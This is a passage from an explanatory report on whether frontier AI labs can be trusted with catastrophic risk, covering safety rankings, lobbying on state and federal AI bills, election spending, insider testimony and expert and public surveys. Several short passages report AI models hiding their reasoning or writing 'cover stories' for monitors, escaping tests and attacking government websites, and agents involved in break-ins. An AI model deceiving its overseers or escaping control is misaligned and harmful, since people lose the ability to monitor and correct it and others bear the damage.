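Other good practices have hardly spread. Anthropic was the only company whose framework described an executive risk officer in detail. Of the nine companies in the Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best provision found in any framework on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic. If labs readily copied one another's best ideas, the median would be much closer to 54 percent, and Anthropic, the leader, would also score higher.

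Labs also copy ways to promise less. Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied their precautions to their rivals' behavior at least ten months before Anthropic's retreat, so Anthropic seems to have followed them. One of the Index's reviewers nevertheless blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic may have led in another case, since Calvin says it was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance. It did so in December 2025, five months before OpenAI. California's new law gave both companies a reason to write one, so imitation may have had little to do with it.

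The evidence supports a more modest version of Amodei's idea. A careful lab can prove that a precaution is practical, which makes it harder for rivals to call it impossible and easier for a government to require it. Stelling and colleagues use this argument to support publishing comparisons of labs. Without outside pressure, the record gives little reason to expect the least careful labs to follow.

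### The least careful capable lab

A careful lab also can't protect the world from a careless one. Suppose four labs have these invented chances of causing a catastrophe over the next few years: 1 percent for lab A, 2 percent for B, 5 percent for C and 20 percent for D. If the chances are independent, the probability that all four avoid a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 74 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 26 percent, and most of that risk comes from D.

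| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No change | 26.3% |
| Lab A closes | 25.5% |
| Labs B and C become as safe as A | 22.4% |
| Lab D halves its risk to 10% | 17.0% |

Total risk would barely fall if lab A, the safest, closed or became perfectly safe. Even if A persuaded B and C to match its standards, the total would fall by less than half as much as it would if D, the least careful lab, halved its own risk. This is why critics say that the least careful capable lab may determine the risk for everyone.

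The same example can also support the race-to-the-top defense. If A's presence lowers D's risk from 20 percent to anything below about 19.2 percent, A does more good than harm. But if competition from A makes D even slightly more reckless, the world would be safer without A. So the defense depends on how A affects the least careful lab, and the companies at the bottom of the Index have copied the fewest precautions.

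In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that careless labs will be too incompetent to be dangerous. They cite a headline from July 2025, when xAI introduced a pornographic chatbot companion and won a military contract while its most advanced chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler. The episode shows that a careless lab can still attract important customers, but not that it can reach the frontier first.

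The least careful lab may not be the riskiest at any given moment. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their capabilities were limited, and less capable models elsewhere might be safe for the same reason, even if their makers behave badly. The serious break-ins of 2026 involved agents from the two companies at the top of the Index. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, thinks luck partly explains why Anthropic has had no incident as bad as OpenAI's. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety.

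The weakest-lab argument therefore holds only if some lab is both careless and capable. A careless lab that is a year behind may meet both conditions when it catches up, unless its standards have improved by then.

### Rankings that change

A lab's ranking can change quickly, so trust based on one edition of the Index can soon be out of date. In the roughly seven months between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. SpaceX bought xAI during that time, and xAI then missed the survey for the first time since the Index began. The change of owner may have had nothing to do with the lower ranking or the missed survey.

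Small changes in rank mean little. Only 0.01 points separate Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud, and Meta climbed two places while its grade rose only from D to D+. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer between editions, and it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

Rankings can also stay the same while standards fall. Anthropic came first in both editions, even though it withdrew its promise to pause in the time between them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs too, and the Index's reviewers found that since 2024 all four companies had reversed earlier bans on military work. When the leading labs lower their standards together under the same commercial and political pressure, the differences among them offer less protection than a ranking suggests.

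### Which charge survives the differences

The charge about rights is unaffected by any of this, because it doesn't depend on how careful a company is.

The absolute charge can also survive, but only if critics can make it against the best lab. Finding fault with xAI is easy and proves nothing about Anthropic. As Mowshowitz puts it, a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment." The ratings support this view, because even the leading labs can't show that they could control much more capable models. The ratings don't establish that today's models already pose an intolerable risk, and METR's best guess was that Anthropic's didn't. Under Saunders' standard, which demands overwhelming evidence before a lab imposes a serious risk on others, a critic could still say that a best guess is not enough.

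Critics can't claim that private labs in general are less fit than whoever would replace them, because new leadership might make everyone safer at the worst lab and less safe at the best. They have to name both the lab and the replacement. They can make a better comparative argument against the system as a whole, in which each lab sets its own limits and the public bears the combined risk. That argument gets stronger as the differences among labs grow, but it supports a minimum standard for every capable lab rather than a takeover of the most careful one.

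## Lobbying and political spending on AI law

Only law could set a minimum standard for every capable lab, and the labs have spent years trying to influence the law. Critics argue that a lab fit to manage catastrophic risk would know its own judgment could fail and would therefore accept outside checks. In their view, a lab that resists binding rules gives the public a reason not to let it police itself.

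Lobbying against a rule is strongest as evidence that a lab is unfit to hold catastrophic risk when the rule requires only what the lab already does and applies equally to its rivals, since neither compliance costs nor competition explains the opposition. The evidence is also stronger when a lab privately opposes a rule it publicly supports. It is weaker when the lab proposes an alternative that would constrain it just as much, or when people with no financial stake object to the same rule for the same reasons.

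### The EU's AI Act

In June 2023, while OpenAI's leaders were publicly calling for regulation, TIME reported that the company had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though people could put it to high-risk uses. The European Parliament's version of the Act did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk. Many people with no stake in AI companies also think the law should regulate uses rather than models, but that view is hard to reconcile with the risk scale OpenAI published in December 2023, which rated models by their capabilities.

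Later in 2023 the French lab Mistral opposed binding rules on models, and France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. They lost, and the final Act puts binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models trained using more than 10^25 computing operations.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that labs could use to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, which makes its refusal less significant. Signing required little extra work from labs that already had a safety framework.

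### California and New York

OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on the three most important state bills.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plans, audits, the ability to shut a model down | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Safety plans and incident reports; at first also a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk |
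| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Worried that it was too broad; supported the signed version |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and wanted a federal law instead | Did not endorse it; asked California to accept federal or EU commitments as compliance | Supported the signed version but still wanted a federal law |
| Result | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Governor signed it in September 2025 | Governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite |

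Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk supported it. The original bill would have let California's attorney general sue a lab for inadequate precautions before anyone was hurt. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to narrow that power and to rely more on liability after a catastrophe, when a court could consider how good the lab's safety plan had been. It also asked them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. Legislators made many of these changes, and Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

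Critics can fairly object that labs could not pay the damages for the largest harms, so Anthropic was asking California to rely on liability, its weakest tool against catastrophe.

Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long post in December 2026, which the news site 凤凰网 reproduces in full in Chinese translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He says Anthropic quickly concluded that all the large AI companies loathed SB 1047, and that the governor would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them was at least neutral. (Anthropic had about 500 employees and didn't count as large.) Amodei says he spent weeks on the bill, drafting alternative versions and trying to soften the rest of the industry's opposition. By his account, he nearly succeeded, but the other companies still found the amended bill too strict. One investor made what Amodei describes as mafia-style threats to get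 Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

Outsiders can't check the private part of this story. Even the weakened bill was vetoed, which is consistent with his reading of the politics. But if he is right, the large labs' opposition was close to decisive, and that is more damaging to the industry as a whole than anything the critics say about Anthropic.

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that Congress, not California, should regulate frontier AI. A company that sincerely held this view would likely support a binding federal law. In March 2025 OpenAI instead asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Its 2026 proposal for federal evaluations went further, but still didn't let the evaluators block a model.

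SB 53 was a milder successor to SB 1047. Critics call it watered down, and Amodei partly agrees. In 凤凰网's translation, he says Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, but the bill's author had to compromise until another large AI company would at least stay neutral. He argues that passing SB 53 made it possible to push stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also claims Anthropic played a key role in an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country.

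New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the amended bill, but by then it no longer included a provision that could stop them from releasing a model.

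*Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, also found that the strictest proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators may simply have been cautious about a new technology. Still, labs' endorsement of laws that mostly require what they were already doing is poor evidence that they accept outside control.

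### Federal preemption

Preemption is a federal rule that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. In spring 2025, the House voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Trump administration tried again to secure preemption through the annual defense bill and failed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* recounts that the administration then turned to an executive order, and that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia resisted a related effort by the federal communications regulator.

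In 2026 the White House asked Congress for sector-specific national standards that would override state AI laws, but also told it not to create a new AI rulemaking body, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. This would remove state rules without making anyone specifically responsible for catastrophic risk. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* says a bipartisan House draft in June offered more in exchange, combining independent safety audits and incident reports with a three-year override of state laws on developing models.

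Anthropic responded within a week. It urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks and asked for mandatory independent safety tests, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). This position has a disadvantage for Anthropic, since a national company usually prefers one set of rules to fifty.

People can oppose a federal safety bill in good faith, however. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the House draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. Bullock works at a legal research institute, not a company that sells models. Critics could not fairly have faulted a lab for opposing the draft for the same reason.

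### Lobbyists and election money

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the last full year, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to disclosures filed with Congress. These totals cover every subject on which a company lobbies, including privacy and children's safety in Meta's case, so they are a poor measure of lobbying on catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic spent similar amounts but lobbied for different policies.

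Election spending has clearer aims. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network in AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges and opposes what it considers excessive regulation. Its main backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Meta set up its own committees for state elections, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and supports a rival network of super PACs.

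Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), published in The Intercept, found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). The two groups spent about 42 percent of that, $21.3 million, for or against Alex Bores in a single race for a House seat in New York City. Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act as a state legislator, lost in June.

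Critics have a strong case here. When wealthy backers of a lab help pay for a campaign against the author of a safety law, other legislators can see that they might be targeted too if they write the next one. But Leading the Future is separate from OpenAI, and Brockman gave his own money, though his role at the company weakens that distinction. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

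Bot Mutiny also cites The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. If true, people who ask the public to trust private developers were hiding how they influenced the public's representatives.

The money achieved little in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left. By then, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the candidate they backed most heavily in the general election lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed. Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger over AI data centers, according to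 Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) puts the combined spending of the cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto, leaving roughly $80 million from AI. In races where the money could have changed the result, most of it went to losing candidates. White argues that crypto's influence in Congress depended largely on lawmakers' fear of its money, and that the results have weakened that fear. The same is probably true of AI, although a legislator considering a safety bill may remember the Bores race better than the November defeats.

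### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Ackerman was attacking a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices and that Politico obtained in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of passing its thresholds (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

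Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the labs could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The department could then stop the model only by persuading a federal court.

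*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluator. It would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model to the developer, users and the public, but is not told to weigh the harm of letting the model go ahead. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI-policy advocate who has argued with Amodei over Anthropic's record, concluded that a court would probably find it harder to restrict a frontier model than under existing law. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress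 could tighten the rules.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to the bill's critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft translated Anthropic's published policy proposals into legal language and left out newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing. He said the thresholds came straight from California law and would not shield companies from liability for smaller harms. He added that states would keep their laws on children and whistleblowers, and that people could still sue under ordinary state liability law. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but with safeguards against officials abusing the power to halt a model. He promised to revise the language on preemption and said the thresholds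 probably needed another look.

Hashim grants that the draft has good provisions on labs' security and improves on the House bill in its coverage of containment failures and AI that automates AI research. He also thinks Anthropic wrote it as a company that a capricious administration had already tried to punish, which is an understandable reason to want a judge involved.

The words "foreseeable" and "imminent" would be harder to satisfy than the threshold of 50 deaths, which attracted a lot of anger. Catastrophic risk involves far more than 50 deaths, so any model that posed it would easily pass that threshold. But suppose officials believed that a model had a 1 percent chance of escaping control within two years and killing millions of people. The expected deaths would run to tens of thousands, yet a judge might well decide that the danger was neither foreseeable enough nor imminent. The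 department would also have to rely largely on the findings of an evaluator whom the lab had chosen and paid.

Cimino's workplace comparison doesn't quite support his argument either. Mowshowitz notes that under federal safety law, officials can get a temporary court order against an imminently dangerous workplace without first notifying the employer. He thinks officials need at least that much power over AI, and that a model should be withdrawn before the case is argued, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He says officials already do this informally, as they did with an earlier version of Anthropic's Fable model, and that everyone would be better off with a formal procedure that companies could quickly challenge in court.

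In his December post, Amodei made a more interesting argument for the courts. He thinks agencies with unlimited power to block products often become lax because nobody makes them follow a disciplined procedure. Agencies that must justify their decisions, he argues, tend to be more rigorous. That may be true, but the Food and Drug Administration is one counterexample. It can refuse to approve a drug without first persuading a judge, and its critics usually complain that it is too slow.

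Amodei also took responsibility for mistakes in the draft, saying that it looked too much like a complete bill and that its preemption was too broad. He wrote that he had not read it because it was a quick exercise, not a serious attempt to pass a law. When the draft leaked, an Anthropic spokesperson had called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." The two statements can be reconciled, but Anthropic, which warns of existential risk, was offering Congress legislative text that its chief executive had not read.

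### Telling caution from self-interest

The labs' defenders point out that some labs have supported binding rules. Free-market critics call this regulatory capture, where an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The usual mechanism is a fixed cost that only large companies can afford. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a lab with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half.

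Amodei says he read the economic literature on regulatory capture while working on SB 1047 and concluded that capture happens in some industries but that critics apply the idea badly to AI. He has a stake in the question, but the laws give him some support. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they don't burden the start-ups that Anthropic is supposedly trying to shut out. Anthropic's draft bill better fits another version of the charge, that a lab expecting regulation anyway can gain by supporting a weak federal law that replaces stronger state laws and is hard to tighten later.

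If both opposing and supporting a rule can be selfish, a lab's position on a bill is weak evidence of its motives by itself. Evidence is useful only if a careful lab and a selfish one would probably behave differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab would oppose a badly drafted bill 40 percent of the time and a selfish one 60 percent. Someone who began with even odds would then think a lab that opposed the bill was 60 percent likely to be selfish, a small change from 50. If instead a careful lab would help defeat the author of a moderate safety law 2 percent of the time and a selfish one 20 percent, the same person would think a lab that did so was about 91 percent likely to be selfish.

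By this test, the campaign against Bores is more informative, at least about its funders, than OpenAI's letter against SB 1047. It is also informative that OpenAI asked for federal action but did not back a binding federal law, because a careful lab that objected only to state regulation would have had no reason not to. By contrast, Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium, which a purely selfish lab would have welcomed or stayed quiet about. According to 凤凰网's text, Amodei attributed part of the government's hostility toward Anthropic to the company's lobbying for state laws.

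The most useful evidence is what a lab asks legislators to remove from a bill. Labs have generally been willing to accept duties to publish, test and report, but much less willing to give an outsider the power to stop them, which would take control of catastrophic risk away from them. Anthropic asked California to narrow the state's power to enforce the law before harm occurs, and the company's own federal draft made it difficult to block a model. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing a power to block at all, which Amodei says no other large AI company had done before.

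Amodei has since promised to support compulsory audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, waiting periods before a lab uses new models to build better ones, and a government power to block releases on safety grounds. He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a poor reception outside the company. Anthropic may therefore risk little by making the promise unless one of these bills looks likely to pass. If that happens, the amendments Anthropic requests will be better evidence of its commitment than the endorsement.

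## Testimony from insiders, expert surveys and public opinion

Testimony from employees is the most direct evidence of how a lab makes decisions, because they hear what executives say in private and see test results that the lab may never publish. But only some of them talk, and OpenAI once used contracts to stop its employees from doing so.

### OpenAI's agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing vested equity they had already earned. Saunders, who received one of these non-disparagement agreements, writes that OpenAI threatened people with the loss of millions of dollars, kept the agreements secret from current employees and refused to negotiate. He had planned to leave mostly quietly, but the agreements destroyed his trust in the company.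 They could also have hidden a dispute over safety if OpenAI had fired a dissenting member of the group that advised on dangerous models, then pressed that person to sign away the right to tell the public or the government.

Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to equity, and had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements.

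This episode is documented in writing, so it is stronger evidence than most insider testimony. It shows that OpenAI tried to limit what outsiders could learn from the people best placed to tell them. It also means that former employees' silence before May 2024 is not evidence that they were content.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four still employed there signed anonymously. They argued that labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated. They asked labs to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements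 over risk-related concerns, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

The letter described obstacles to speaking out and did not accuse any lab of a specific dangerous act. Concern among staff was already widespread. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author of a report for the US government who found the level of concern "difficult to overstate".

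### One researcher who left and one who stayed

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic (Huamani, 2026). He accused AI companies of racing toward AI that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt and that senior people sound more frightened in private than in the press.

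Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). This makes him more credible, since he gave up money to leave and no longer gains if talk of powerful AI raises Anthropic's value. But he told WIRED at the time that he did not think the company was cutting corners and that he was more worried about competitive pressure (Gonzales, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, 2026). His testimony is therefore better evidence that racing distorts labs' decisions than that Anthropic was negligent.

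Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that he admitted the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful systems. When Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay a few days later, Hubinger shared it and wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

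Hubinger didn't resign, though, and he has more to lose than Coxon and more influence over what Anthropic does next. The two agree about the danger but drew opposite conclusions about whether to stay, which suggests that a resignation often reflects a judgment about where a person can do the most good rather than something only that person knows. People also leave for several reasons at once. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes a wave of warnings and departures that February, including an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry.

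### Doubts among current staff

The broadest account of opinion inside the labs comes from Mills (2026), whose November 24 article in *Scoop* drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed their company could safely release its most powerful internal models, which were hard or even impossible to control in tests. Some of these models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

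Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Two dozen sources show that a serious dispute exists, but not how many employees share the doubts. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, two dozen would be about a quarter of 1 percent. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to call a reporter, and some of the sources may not have been employees. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by 1,100 lab employees, is better evidence of how widespread the concern is. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing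 it took less courage than contradicting an employer.

The report also raises a problem with measuring safety by what labs release. Some insiders favor keeping the best models inside the companies and selling only limited products based on them. Outsiders would then have even less chance to test the models, and a few executives would control abilities that nobody else had.

### A lawsuit built on executives' warnings

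On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing their most advanced models further. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health and enjoyment. They cite models that escaped from tests and attacked government websites, and statements by Amodei, Musk and other leaders that AI could destroy civilization. They say no other industry is allowed to treat developing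 unsafe products as inevitable.

A court order would avoid the judgment-proof problem, because a company can obey an order to stop even if it could never pay for a catastrophe. But California requires private plaintiffs in unfair-competition cases to have lost money or property, so the nonprofits must first show that they have standing to sue. The case had just begun when Claims Journal reported on it on November 13, and Meta had declined to comment while the other companies had not yet responded. Florida's attorney general had asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was also still pending. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over self-harm by users. They also want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

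The executives' statements are good evidence that they know about the danger. That knowledge leaves less excuse for creating the danger, but it doesn't prove that a company is handling it badly. A pilot who reports a faulty engine before takeoff is doing the job well. If the pilot then takes off anyway, the report makes the decision worse. So whether a warning shows candor or unfitness depends on what the speaker does next, which for the labs means their precautions, pauses and broken promises.

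If a court treated the warning itself as the offense, executives would also have a reason to say less about the danger. Companies whose leaders play it down, as reviewers for the AI Safety Index said Mistral's do, would then look better than those whose leaders admit it. The plaintiffs partly avoid this problem by citing incidents as well as statements.

Executives' warnings can also serve their own interests. Saying that a product could end civilization implies that it is very powerful, which may attract investors, and a call for restraint might slow a rival. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause. His fear could have been sincere, but a warning from someone starting an AI company is weaker evidence than one from someone who gives up money to leave one.

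### What 272 experts said

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of experts in 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and about a fifth of them took part. Others joined through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

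For each risk in which they claimed expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack might cause without killing anyone.

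| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, carrying on as before | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition among developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition showed one of the largest drops in estimated risk, so participants apparently thought practical measures could do a lot to reduce racing. Saeri and colleagues warn that the drop may be large partly because higher risks had further to fall. They also left the precautions vague, so participants may have imagined quite different policies. For governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI, the study implies a figure of about 14 percent. One participant put it at 40 percent.

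The participants were not a random sample of experts, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Domain experts also tend to give higher probabilities for extreme events than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, though for a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths. The figure for competition came from only the 68 participants who claimed expertise in it.

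The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly all of the 24 risks. They rated governments, regulators and standards bodies just as high on most of the risks. They gave the general public only 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability, which fits the argument that labs impose risks on people who can't do much about them.

Neither side can use these scores to decide who should be custodian, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability and causal influence. A lab could score highly because it has the skill to prevent a disaster or because it is likely to cause one. Only nine participants worked at frontier AI companies, so the study mostly reflects the views of outsiders. The researchers also worry that the two groups with the most responsibility could fail together, since labs under competitive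 pressure may lobby governments for weaker rules.

### Whom the public trusts

The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, according to Gallup (2026).

When pollsters ask who should be in charge of AI safety, far more people choose government than companies. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found this among 1,690 adults, as did the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* among likely voters. But government does worse when people rate the two separately, as in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025).

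| Poll | What people said | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Should have the final say in safety disputes | 49% | 15% |
| AI Policy Institute | Should lead on safety standards | 62% | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | Have little or no confidence in its handling of AI | 67% | 59% |
| Fathom | Trust it to govern AI | 35% | 50% |

Many people apparently want the government to have authority over AI without expecting it to use that authority well. Only 15 percent of Verasight's respondents chose the companies, even though Verasight gave them the reason that companies "understand the technology better than regulators". In the same survey, 43 percent thought AI companies propose rules mainly to benefit themselves, and 9 percent thought they do so mainly to protect the public. About two-thirds supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund, whether or not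 the question named Senator Sanders as the proposal's author.

These answers are evidence of legitimacy, meaning whose authority people would accept, but much weaker evidence of competence. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Trust in government also depends on who is running it. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 percent in 2024 to 74 percent in 2026, after the presidency had changed hands, while the share among Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. A change in federal regulators' competence is unlikely to explain these opposite shifts.

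Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer, followed by partnerships among countries or between government and business. Private firms and the US government each ranked lower. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms.

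Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China. The European Union was the most trusted, at 53 percent, but none of the labs near the top of the AI Safety Index is based there.

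## Whether the technical expertise exists only inside the labs

The labs' main argument for continuing to make safety decisions is that they understand the technology better than anyone else. This argument deserves more weight than Verasight's respondents gave it. Most people who have trained a frontier model work for a lab, so a government that took over decisions about these models might make worse ones.

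Much of the relevant skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down. Someone who has watched dozens of training runs may recognize that a surprising test score comes from a faulty test rather than a new ability. Evaluators also need computing power for long tests, access to unreleased models, and enough speed to keep up with releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an interval of roughly 110 days between major releases, so about three would come out between annual inspections. A regulator without these resources could block a harmless model, or approve a dangerous one because it didn't know what to look for.

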